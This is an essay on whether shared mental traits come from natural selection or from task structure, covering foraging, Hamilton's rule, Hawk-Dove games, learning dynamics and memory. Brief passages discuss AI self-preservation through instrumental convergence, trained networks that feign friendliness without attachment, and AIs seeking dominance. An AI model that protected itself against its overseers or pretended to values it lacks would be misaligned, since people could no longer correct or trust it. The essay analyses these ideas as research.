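# Whether the Shared Traits of Minds Come from Natural Selection or from the Problems Minds Solve

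## The question, and why life on Earth alone cannot answer it

A cognitive universal is a mental trait that every mind in some broad class should have, such as every evolved mind or every capable learner. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed many, often while speculating about life on other planets. Common candidates are memory, learning, self-preservation and rivalry. The idea now also applies to artificial intelligence, because engineers build systems that learn and plan but have no ancestors that had to survive or reproduce. We have little reason to expect these systems to have a trait that comes from natural selection, but they should have one that comes from the problems any mind has to solve.

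### Predictions about alien minds

Anna Dornhaus, a biologist at the University of Arizona, argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* (2026) that if life exists elsewhere, some of it will almost certainly be good at solving problems. Dornhaus expects aliens that learn and that predict both their surroundings and one another's behavior. One reason is that such skills are widespread on Earth, where even bacteria show learning and social signaling, and insects use tools. The other is that the benefits of flexible behavior should often outweigh its drawbacks, because it lets an animal eat more kinds of food and adjust within its own lifetime to changes that genetic adaptation would take generations to match.

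Learning does not always benefit an animal. Some solitary bees of the American Southwest feed on a single species of cactus and are born able to find and handle its flowers. A bumble bee can learn to feed from any type of flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but an inexperienced one may spend quite a while learning what a flower is. Where nothing changes, the cactus bee has the better strategy. At the other extreme, where the best choice shifts too fast or the cues are too unreliable, experience is useless and learning does not evolve either. Dornhaus therefore expects learning only between these extremes. This is a claim about the statistics of an environment, although Dornhaus states it in terms of reproductive benefit.

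In a more abstract attempt, *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (1997), the cognitive scientist Louis Narens defines cognitive universals as concepts that humans and any civilization capable of interstellar messages could easily interpret. He expects Euclidean geometry and continuous quantity to be among them but doubts that the natural numbers are, because of a result in logic. One set of axioms for the real numbers implies 2 × 3 = 6 and every other particular calculation with whole numbers, yet no formula in that system defines the set of all whole numbers. A civilization could do its engineering calculations this way and have no use for the idea of a prime number.

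For geometry, Narens gives several reasons. Anyone who builds equipment has to move rigid parts around without changing their shape, and a theorem by Helmholtz and Lie shows that, with a few simple conditions added, such free movement is possible only in Euclidean space. Geometry also saves work, since a builder who knows a part's shape in one place can compute how it will lie in another. And animals that recognize an object from a new angle have an advantage over animals that cannot. Physics, economy and evolution all support the same conclusion here, so Narens doesn't need to choose between them, but they don't apply equally to a machine. The point about rigid parts holds for a robot arm whatever its origin, the saving matters only where computation is scarce, and the advantage over rivals doesn't apply to something without ancestors. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, by contrast, bases predictions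 about alien life mainly on natural selection.

### Selection, gradient descent and the task

The usual definition of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

1. The individuals in a population differ in body or behavior.
2. Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction.
3. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

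The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that a population can meet all three conditions and still not change, because selection sometimes holds several variants in balance. More important here, the conditions require inheritance but not genes, and they do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster, and Lewontin calls competition for scarce resources "not integral to the argument". Anyone who predicts rivalry in every evolved mind therefore also needs a premise about scarcity. Selection does not require a mind either. Lewontin describes experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that slowed copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. RNA cannot feel fear, so selection alone is not enough to produce it.

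Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works on a single network and needs no population. The network's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a score called the loss measures its error. For each weight, the algorithm computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, then changes the weight in the direction that lowers the loss (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton 2015).

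One of the functions in Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that a network has one weight, *w*, and that its loss is 2*w*². The slope of the loss is then 4*w*. If *w* starts at −2, the loss is 8 and the slope is −8. The trainer chooses a step size, here 0.1, and the update is

new *w* = −2 − 0.1 × (−8) = −1.2

which brings the loss down to 2.88. A second update moves *w* to −0.72 and the loss to about 1.04. Real training does this to millions or billions of weights at once, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from random samples of the data. Nothing in the procedure corresponds to a parent or a rival. What it shares with natural selection is that changes persist when they improve a score, and both are optimization processes in that sense.

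The task environment is everything the score depends on outside the learner: the problems and the statistical structure of the world that poses them. Foraging is a good example because it has an exact solution. An animal feeding in a patch finds less food the longer it stays, and it must decide when to give up and travel to the next one. By the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, it should leave when its rate of gain in the patch has fallen to the best average rate it can achieve across the whole habitat, travel included. If *r*(*i*) is the food it gains at step *i* and *t* is the travel time, the best stay is the number of steps *n* that maximizes

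(*r*(1) + *r*(2) + … + *r*(*n*)) / (*t* + *n*)

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that starts near 30 and shrinks by about 1% with every step in the patch. A forager should then stay for about 86 steps if the next patch is 50 steps away, and about 115 if it is 100 steps away. The calculation uses no facts about genes or neurons. This type of explanation, which derives a mental ability from the best solution to a problem, is called rational analysis.

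Even when a problem has a best solution, that solution may be hard to find. A forager has to compare its immediate gains with its long-run gains, and *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) warns that common forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, may struggle to represent both. Fonseca and colleagues trained three programs on the task. One learned a world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from its actions, and came to time its departures from patches in line with the theorem. Its decisions also resembled those of many animals more closely than did those of the two programs without a world model. The environment determined the best solution, but each program's design affected how close it came to that solution.

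### Four possible sources of a trait

A trait that many minds share could come from the optimization process, from the task environment, from limits on every mind, or from copying another mind. Fear of damage shows how these differ. "Fear" here means any internal state that makes a system withdraw from things likely to injure it, whether or not the state feels like anything.

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy traces fear to natural selection, the process that optimized animal minds. Ancestors that shrank from injury left more descendants, and Karpathy lists fear among the "packaged survival heuristics" that animals acquired this way, alongside strong drives for status and dominance. Taken strictly, this account implies that a system trained by gradient descent will not fear damage, even if it does dangerous work.

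If a robot learning to walk loses reward whenever a fall ends the attempt, any process that raises its score will tend to make it avoid falls. If the task environment is the source of avoidance, avoidance should appear wherever damage makes a system do worse at its task. It should be absent from a program that labels photographs, because nothing in that task can injure the program. Both accounts predict no fear in the photograph program, so only the robot can be used to test between them.

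Limits on time and computation mostly affect the form that fear takes. An animal with half a second to act cannot work out what every rustle in the grass means. A crude alarm is fast, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed predator. A machine with very little time to compute should on this view also have a crude, easily triggered alarm, while one with plenty of time could assess each danger separately. But a system's reason to avoid damage in the first place must come from something other than scarce computation.

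When a language model appears to be afraid, the obvious guess is that it copied the fear, because it first learned by predicting text that people wrote, much of it about fear. A copied fear should reflect that text rather than the model's own circumstances. Such a model might describe pain in limbs it does not have and overlook dangers peculiar to software, and changing the training text should change what it appears to fear. It may not be afraid at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that predicting what a drunk person will say does not require getting drunk. Karpathy, who thinks language models are very unlike animals, concedes that their training on human writing makes the comparison "muddled".

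### The confound and the ideal test

Every mind studied before AI came from natural selection. These minds also all lived in the same physical world, where objects persist, food runs out and injuries are hard to undo, and had a limited brain or body to think with. When they all share a trait, selection, the problems they faced and their limits explain it equally well. Because these possible causes always occur together, they are confounded, and we cannot separate their effects by observing these minds.

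Studying more animals does little to separate the effects of natural selection from those of the problems minds solve. Dornhaus reports that many skills once thought special to humans and other primates, such as social learning and recognizing individuals, also occur in insects. Where such a skill arose independently, common ancestry cannot explain the resemblance, but selection in the same physical world still produced each case. Discovering alien animals would not settle the question either, since they would have evolved too. There is even less evidence about human-like intelligence, because it has appeared only once. Dornhaus puts its rate at 100% if the whole Earth counts as one trial and roughly one in ten million if each species does.

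An ideal test would change one factor and hold the others fixed.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What follows if fear of damage disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent replaces natural selection | Task, limits, no human data | It depended on selection |
| Damage no longer costs anything | Optimization process, limits, no human data | It depended on the task |
| The learner gets far more time and computation | Optimization process, task, no human data | It depended on limits |
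| Human text leaves the training data | Optimization process, task, limits | It came from copying |

A trait could fail more than one of these tests, if it needs both a certain process and a certain task.

Nobody has run the whole set, but neuroscientists have a partial version. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, propose to study why brains work as they do by optimizing artificial networks for human-like tasks. Earlier findings had encouraged them. Networks trained only to recognize images responded to pictures in ways similar to monkey brains. "You know that so did not have to be," Nancy Kanwisher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. Comparing the networks with brains keeps the task roughly constant but changes the optimization process, the material and much else. A match is therefore more informative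 than a mismatch, because a match shows that natural selection was not necessary for the shared feature, whereas a mismatch could come from any of the other differences.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could test gradient descent in the same environment that shaped human values. Biologists are still guessing at what made humans friendly or honest, so an imitation of the ancestral environment would probably leave out something vital. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a second run of evolution from the jellyfish stage would almost certainly end differently. If so, a fair test would need many runs of each process. They expect gradient descent to produce different values from natural selection even in an identical environment, partly because natural selection had to act through a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly.

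### Ability and motive

Their examples are friendship and honesty, while the brain comparisons concern image recognition. These are different kinds of trait. Universals of ability, such as memory and world models, concern what a mind can do, while universals of motive, such as survival and dominance, concern what it tries to bring about. Dornhaus distinguishes the two, arguing that intelligence serves to reach goals but does not define them. Some microbes are highly altruistic, and some fairly intelligent animals live alone.

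Predictions about motives usually start from a history of selection. Jerome Barkow, quoted in Cato Unbound's *adapted aliens* (2014), suggests that aliens who owe their intelligence partly to competition for mates may try to impress us with art, and that a history of groups preying on each other would leave them ethnocentric. Dornhaus expects every extraterrestrial species to "care about maximizing reproduction" and to gather and defend resources. The same would apply to machines that truly copied themselves, if their makers left them alone for many generations. This reasoning covers anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, whatever it is made of, but it gives no reason to expect such motives in a machine that does not reproduce.

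Abilities depend less on what is being rewarded. Memory helps with almost any task in which the past bears on the present, whether the reward is offspring or a lower loss. The evidence could therefore support both the task as the source of memory and selection as the source of dominance.

Some traits do not fit neatly into either group. Dornhaus lists the balance between exploration and exploitation among the things that all evolved species care about, but any forager that learns faces that problem, whether or not it evolved. Survival is harder to place. Animals avoid death because their ancestors did, but a machine with almost any goal may need to keep running to reach it, an argument called instrumental convergence. A trained system that protects itself could be doing so for that reason, or because it learned from human writing that minds do not want to die.

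## The case for selection among competitors

The argument for natural selection starts with organs such as eyes and wings. Each has many parts that work together, and chance would almost never assemble them. If natural selection is the only process that can build such organs, every complex organism in the universe descends from ancestors that out-reproduced their rivals, and its mind should show the effects of that history.

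### Why life everywhere should have evolved

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins made this argument in a 1983 paper, "Universal Darwinism". According to Living Control Systems' *Universal Selection Theory*, the paper concludes that repeated blind variation and selection is the only available scientific explanation that could, even in principle, account for such complexity. The best-known alternative is Lamarck's, in which animals pass on changes they acquire through use. Dawkins thought it inadequate on any planet, according to *Darwin Machines, Universal Darwinism*. Exercise enlarges a muscle, but light passing through the lens of an eye does not make the lens clearer, so inheriting acquired changes would not produce an eye. Like Lewontin's conditions, the argument does not depend on DNA. In Edge's interview *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins says that coded information able to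 copy itself could become the basis of Darwinian selection wherever it arises.

The biologist Samuel Levin and colleagues apply the argument to other planets in *Darwin's Aliens* (2019). They allow an exception for very simple molecules. A molecule might copy itself perfectly and never vary, or make so many errors that its line soon decays, and in neither case would natural selection improve it. But such a molecule would never acquire metabolism, movement or senses. Anything we would notice as life must have evolved by natural selection, or have a designer that did.

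Levin and colleagues also predict that complex aliens will consist of parts within parts, with some arrangement at each level that aligns the parts' interests. They base this on life on Earth, where large jumps in complexity came when units that had once reproduced separately merged into a larger one, as when cells formed bodies and insects formed colonies. Since selection favors units that copy themselves at the expense of others, such a merger lasts only if something removes the conflict between the parts. A human body grows from one cell, so its cells share the same genes, and a skin cell can pass those genes on by helping the sperm or eggs that carry them. Slime molds that bring together genetically different cells have only a limited division of labor, because cells that cheat can spread.

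The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum gives a shorter version of the argument in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*. He says that life must begin simply, and that complexity can accumulate only if favorable changes remain and unfavorable ones disappear, which he equates with natural selection. This is hard to dispute for a planet without engineers. But gradient descent also keeps favorable changes, and a trained network can become very complex without reproducing. In *Universal Darwinism*, a talk about Dawkins's paper, the philosopher of science Tim Lewens (2021) defends the weaker claim that adaptation has always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in the adapted system's history. This could cover a neural network, because the people who designed it evolved, but it gives no reason to expect the network to share their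 motives.

A history of selection does not show that selection explains a particular trait. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects because, according to Kershenbaum, a wing is just about the only way to fly. Selection produced each wing, but the physics of moving through air determined what it had to be, which is why airplanes have wings too. Kershenbaum expects some features to recur because of the laws of physics and others because of the laws of evolution, and puts social life in the second group. If selection has its own cognitive universals, the best place to look for them is in how animals treat one another.

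### How selection produces motives

An animal can behave in ways that raise its reproductive success without knowing what reproductive success is. It only has to inherit tendencies that helped its ancestors leave descendants, such as a taste for sugar or an urge to feed a begging chick.

Helping is harder to explain, because a helper gives up something that another animal gains. The biologist W. D. Hamilton offered a solution in 1964. A tendency to help will spread if

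*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose that a bird gives up one chick of its own and enables its full sister to raise three more than she otherwise would. The sister has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same copy of a rare gene, so *r* is 1/2. The gene loses 1 through the helper and gains 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 through the sister, and helping spreads. If the recipient is a half-sister, *r* is 1/4 and the gain is only 0.75, so the same act makes the gene rarer. A cousin, with *r* at 1/8, would have to gain more than eight chicks.

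Some wild long-tailed tits help to raise young that are not their own. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) reports that these helpers are less likely to survive as a result. Hamilton's rule also sets a limit on self-preservation. If *c* is one life and *b* is three siblings' lives, with equal prospects of breeding, the benefit weighted by relatedness is again 1.5, against a *c* of 1, so selection can favor an animal that dies for its siblings.

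The Hawk-Dove game is a similar model of rivalry, in which two animals meet over a resource. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares with another Dove and retreats from a Hawk. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a case in which winning the prize adds 2 points and an injury subtracts 4. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or get hurt, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

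| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

A population of Doves cannot last, because a single Hawk among them earns 2 while they earn 1. A population of Hawks cannot last either, because a Dove among them always retreats and earns 0 while they earn −1. If a fraction *p* of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk earns 2 − 3*p* on average and a Dove earns 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/2. Below that point Hawks do better and increase, and above it they decline, so the population settles with half its members playing Hawk. Everyone then averages 0.5, half of what each would earn in a population of Doves.

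The proportion of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, as long as injury costs more than the prize is worth. With a prize worth 2, raising the cost of injury to 8 lowers the proportion to a quarter. If the prize is worth more than the injury costs, everyone fights. So even if resources are scarce, selection should produce a level of aggression that depends on the prize and the risk of injury, rather than a fixed drive to dominate.

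### Friendship and honesty

People are also loyal to friends who are not relatives, and sometimes honest when lying would benefit them. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace both to peculiarities of natural selection. They argue that our ancestors did better if others saw them as good allies. Someone can give that impression by being a real friend or by knowing how to pretend in every situation. Genes for real friendship are simpler, and a genome has little room for the longer instructions that pretending would require, or for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to look honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe, so a general preference for honesty served them better than case-by-case calculation.

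Gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is much weaker than natural selection's. A large network can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can act friendly in the situations its training rewards without having any general attachment. This is one reason they expect gradient descent to produce different values even in an identical environment.

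*Human Values Are Contingent*, also part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds another difference in its account of empathy. It suggests that early humans predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, which worked because all human brains are alike. This modeling was never fully separate from the person's own feelings, so we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. An AI in training does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about humans as something unlike itself.

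Much of this could apply to a machine too. Genome size is specific to evolved life, but a machine's abilities also appear in some order. A network that had to seem honest early in training, before it could tell which lies would succeed, might also acquire a general habit of honesty. A network trained among copies of itself would be surrounded by minds that work as it does, so it could use the same shortcut to empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their evolutionary story as a guess.

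Even if the story is right, it does not make friendship a cognitive universal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions. They also imagine aliens that became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might track exactly who shares 50% of their ancestry and who shares 12.5%, and never develop general kindness. Friendship would then need both natural selection and a particular history, so many evolved minds would lack it.

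In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a broader form. In his version, knowing that evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want outside the setting that shaped it. That would also weaken predictions about alien motives, since a species that can send messages between stars probably no longer lives as its ancestors did.

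### Rivals as part of the environment

The Hawk-Dove table contains nothing about birth or inheritance. Anything that gains from the prize and loses from an injury faces the same four payoffs, and if it can learn, it should reach a similar level of aggression. If this objection is right, rivals are part of the task environment, like food and weather.

In *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, a book excerpt published in Nautilus, Kershenbaum imagines robots that redesign themselves with foresight. A robot gazelle, for example, gives its descendants longer legs because it knows that they will help. Kershenbaum concedes that such robots could bypass natural selection, but they would still compete with others as intelligent as themselves, and Kershenbaum expects exploitation wherever it is advantageous.

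The objection also has a mathematical form. Biologists describe selection in games with the replicator equation. If *x* is a strategy's share of the population, *f* is its average payoff and *F* is the average payoff of the whole population, then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(*f* − *F*)

A strategy spreads when it earns more than average. If 10% of a population plays Hawk, Hawks earn 1.7, Doves earn 0.9, and the average is 0.98. The Hawk share then rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1.7 − 0.98) = 0.072.

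Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that the same equation can describe individuals who learn and never reproduce. Their result applies to one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, now known as Cross learning. The learner chooses each action with a certain probability and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. It then makes the action it chose more likely and all the others less likely. If *x* is now the probability of an action and *a* is a small step size, the rule is

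- after choosing the action, add *a* × *r* × (1 − *x*) to *x*
- after choosing a different action, subtract *a* × *r* × *x* from *x*

A larger reward changes the learner's probabilities more. Averaged over the actions the learner might take, the change in one action's probability *x* is *a* × *x*(*f* − *F*), where *a* is the step size, *f* is that action's average reward, and *F* is the learner's average reward from all its actions. Apart from the step size, this is the replicator equation, with probabilities inside one learner in place of shares of a population.

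In the Hawk-Dove game, the average change in a learner's probability of playing Hawk matches the replicator equation. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 3 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner and its opponent each play Hawk 10% of the time, and the learner's step size is 0.01. Playing Hawk brings an average reward of 0.9 and raises the probability of Hawk by 0.0081. Playing Dove brings about 0.63 and lowers it by about 0.00063. Weighted by how often the learner plays each, the average change is 0.00024. The replicator equation gave 0.072, which also becomes 0.00024 when divided by 3 for the rescaling and multiplied by the step size.

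Börgers and Sarin described their result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". The result is exact only as the step size shrinks toward zero, and only over a fixed stretch of time. But in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (2015), Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues found that pairs of Cross learners closely followed the predicted paths in simulations of three games with a step size of 0.001. They also review extensions to other methods, including Q-learning, in which a program estimates the value of each action. The equation for Q-learning has a second term for exploration, which acts like mutation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) lists further extensions to games in which the players' actions change their environment.

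The match has limits even in simple games. Garrido-Merchán expects a population of self-interested learners to settle at the same proportion of Hawks as the animals do. That is plausible for a large group whose members meet at random, but two learners that only ever meet each other will behave differently. If one plays Hawk 60% of the time and the other 40%, the more aggressive learner earns an average of 0.8 from Hawk and 0.6 from Dove, so it plays Hawk more often. Its opponent earns 0.2 from Hawk and 0.4 from Dove, so it plays Hawk less often. Eventually one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. The replicator equation also predicts this when it treats each learner as a separate population.

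Some learners do not follow the replicator equation. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, replicator dynamics circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, built a learning algorithm on different equations, whose dynamics do reach it. Whether a learner reaches the equilibrium set by the game therefore depends on how it learns.

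Competition can also produce elaborate behavior in learners that never reproduce. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

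The researchers expected that to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first. Each new strategy changed the problem for the other team, much as a faster predator changes the problem for its prey. The agents learned all of this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without evolved rewards or population-based training, which copies the more successful networks.

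The designers wrote the conflict into the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competitive tactics do not need natural selection, but it provides little evidence about where a wish to compete comes from. It is still a problem for the argument, made by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among others, that machines will not try to dominate because they did not evolve. Dominance may also benefit AI systems that compete for something scarce.

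### Motives that need reproduction

Defenders of the selection view can reply that the payoffs of a game leave out who is related to whom. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, showed how much relatedness matters by evolving simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep it, for a reward of *c*, or share it, which gave the robot nothing and the other seven a reward of *b* to divide. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the strengths of the 33 connections in the network that controlled it. In each of 500 generations, robots with higher scores had more offspring.

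The researchers tried five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*) and five levels of relatedness (*r*), from random strangers to groups of clones, with 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of 50%. Unrelated robots hardly shared even when *c*/*b* was only 0.01. Strangers and clones differed only in relatedness. They had the same arena, sensors and payoffs, and could not remember past encounters.

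Other simulations gave similar results. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help, while robots paired with strangers helped less often than expected by chance. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Waibel's team with small and large food items. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small items, which they could move alone, while related robots worked together to push the large ones at a cost to themselves. When the arena held only large items, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them because there was no selfish alternative. Payoffs can therefore produce cooperation that benefits everyone involved, but not sacrifice for kin.

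Under natural selection, clones have almost no conflict of interest. But if a robot in Waibel's arena learned from its own rewards instead of evolving, it would keep every item, even if its companions were exact copies of itself, because sharing never brings it any reward. The hide-and-seek agents are a real case of such conflict. By default, hiders and seekers all ran on a single set of weights, so the seekers hunted identical copies of themselves. The agents went through the same six stages when each had its own weights.

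An engineer could make a learner behave as if it had relatives by adding half of its companion's gains to its own reward. A companion's gain of 3 would then count as 1.5 for the learner, so giving up 1 to produce it would be worthwhile, as it was for the bird and its sister. But the engineer chose the one-half, whereas in animals it follows from how they inherit their genes.

The reply also covers parental care. A parent that feeds a chick gives up food and safety and usually gets neither back, so a learner rewarded for its own food and safety would have no reason to do it. Feeding the chick raises the parent's score only when the score counts descendants. Mating also requires a species whose members combine their genes. Aliens that reproduced by cloning could have kin and young without any courtship or sexual jealousy. An older dialogue by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences lists parental love,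 romance and honor together as bearing the "design signature" of natural selection. Parental love and romance fit that description much better than honor, since honor could also benefit individuals in any group whose members remember how others have treated them.

These motives depend on reproduction, not on whether the process is blind. An engineer could put simulated animals in a world where they breed, reward each for its surviving descendants, and use gradient descent to teach them to look after their young. Reproduction would then be part of the task. Natural selection differs because it applies this reward to anything that copies itself with heritable differences, without anyone having to choose it.

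Care for young, favoritism toward kin and, in species that have sexes, the desire for mates are therefore the motives that most distinctively support the selection view. Kershenbaum cautions that even for these motives, we do not know what aliens have in place of genes, and they may be related to one another in ways that make their social lives completely different from ours. Rivalry over food or territory is weaker evidence of selection, because learners in the same contest can acquire it too. So is simple self-preservation, which instrumental convergence could also produce. A mind that generally protected itself but gave up its life for three siblings, and not for three strangers, would be much harder to explain without natural selection.

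## The case for the structure of the problem

Favoring kin makes sense only for something that reproduces, but many other habits of mind make sense for anything that has to cross difficult ground. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon explains why with the example of an ant walking home over a beach shaped by wind and waves. The ant has a general sense of where home lies but sees only a short way ahead, so it climbs steep ridges at an angle and goes around pebbles as it meets them. Simon argues that the ant's path looks complicated because the beach is complicated, and that the ant may be following a few simple rules.

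Another small creature with a home in the same place might take much the same route as the ant, and Simon thought a machine might too. He imagined a robot the size of the ant, with similar legs and senses and a few rules about slopes and obstacles. The robot would have no ancestors, but its path should bend in roughly the same places as the ant's.

Simon then made the same claim about people, that a human thinker is quite simple and the complexity of human thought mostly reflects the world. To make this plausible, he counted everything a person has memorized as part of the environment, which would include the thousands of positions a chess master remembers. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it leaves very little inside the thinker to explain.

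### When it pays to have a mind

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general version, the environmental complexity thesis, in *Naturalism and teleology* (1996). It holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. In *Externalism and internalism* (1996), a chapter of the same book, he calls an explanation externalist if it explains a property of an organism by something in the organism's surroundings, and internalist if it explains that property by other properties of the organism.

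Natural selection counts as an externalist explanation on this definition, because it fits organisms to their surroundings. Godfrey-Smith told Richard Marshall, in the interview *philosophy of biology*, that one can be an externalist about evolution and an internalist about learning. Steven Pinker, for example, thinks that evolution fitted the human mind to the world by building complex machinery into it, and that this machinery lets a child learn a language. So the selection view and the problem view agree that minds fit the world, but disagree about whether the fit requires a history of reproduction.

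Complexity does not always favor cognition. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modeled a jellyfish that can flee from predators. Without a sensor, its best policy is to swim fast all the time, which is safe but wastes energy. With a sensor it can slow down when the water seems empty, but it will sometimes miss a predator. Let *R* be the energy at stake in needless fleeing divided by the loss at stake in missed predators, each weighted by how often the situation arises. When *R* is near 1, both mistakes matter about equally, and Turner and colleagues call the environment complex. When *R* is near 0, predators are nearly all that matters, and the environment is regular. A sensor is worth having if

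*R* × (chance of staying calm when no predator is there) − (chance of missing a predator) > cost of the sensor

A poor sensor might get each situation right 69.1% of the time. If *R* is 0.9, the left side is 0.9 × 0.691 − 0.309 = 0.313, and the sensor is worth a fair amount of energy. If *R* is 0.3, the left side is −0.102, so the animal would do better without the sensor even if it used no energy. But if *R* is still 0.3 and the jellyfish flees at the faintest touch, it stays calm in empty water only 30.9% of the time and misses just 6.7% of predators, and the left side rises to 0.026. A jumpy animal can therefore benefit from a poor sensor in a world where a balanced one cannot. Turner and colleagues conclude that both complexity and regularity can promote cognition, and that regularity limits which kinds of sensor and bias can first arise. They measure losses in fitness, but an engineer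 could measure them in repair bills and get the same policy for a robot.

Godfrey-Smith has since changed his mind about part of the thesis. He still thinks that cognition helps with complexity, but he told Marshall that he was wrong to defend this as an externalist view, because what counts as complex depends on the organism and on how it has already changed its surroundings. He again called the link to externalism a mistake in 2017. Two agents on the same beach may not face the same problem if only one of them can fly. A cognitive universal that comes from the task environment should therefore hold only for minds that share the task.

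### Rational analysis

Simon's hypothesis needs a method for working out what a given environment demands. Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is one. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, lists six steps, and human memory was one of his main examples:

1. State the goal. Memory should bring up the facts that a person needs now.
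2. Model the environment. This means finding out how the past use of a fact predicts whether someone will need it again.
3. Assume as little as possible about the costs of computation. Here the only assumption is that considering a memory costs something.
4. Derive the best behavior from the first three steps.
5. Compare it with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and start again.

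The fourth step gives a simple rule for memory. The search should consider memories in order of how likely they are to be needed, and stop once *pG* falls below *C*, where *p* is the probability that a memory is needed, *G* is the benefit of finding a needed one, and *C* is the effort of considering it. If the benefit of a successful recall is 20 times the effort of considering a memory, the search should leave out any memory with less than a 5% chance of being needed. This kind of forgetting is sensible because no system can keep an unlimited number of facts equally ready.

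To estimate *p*, Anderson turned to libraries. He could not follow people around to see when they used each fact, but researchers had already measured how past loans of a book predict future ones, and how past uses of a computer file predict later ones. The two patterns were similar. A model of library loans by Quentin Burrell assumes that books differ in popularity, that each book's popularity fades, and that loans otherwise come at random. Without the fading, a book borrowed *n* times in *t* days should go out about

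(*v* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*)

times a day from then on, where *v* and *b* describe how popularity varies across the library. If *v* is 1 and *b* is 10, a book with 4 loans in 40 days has an expected rate of 5/50, or once every ten days. After another 50 days on the shelf the estimate is 5/100, or once every twenty. The longer an item goes unused, the less likely it is that anyone will need it tomorrow.

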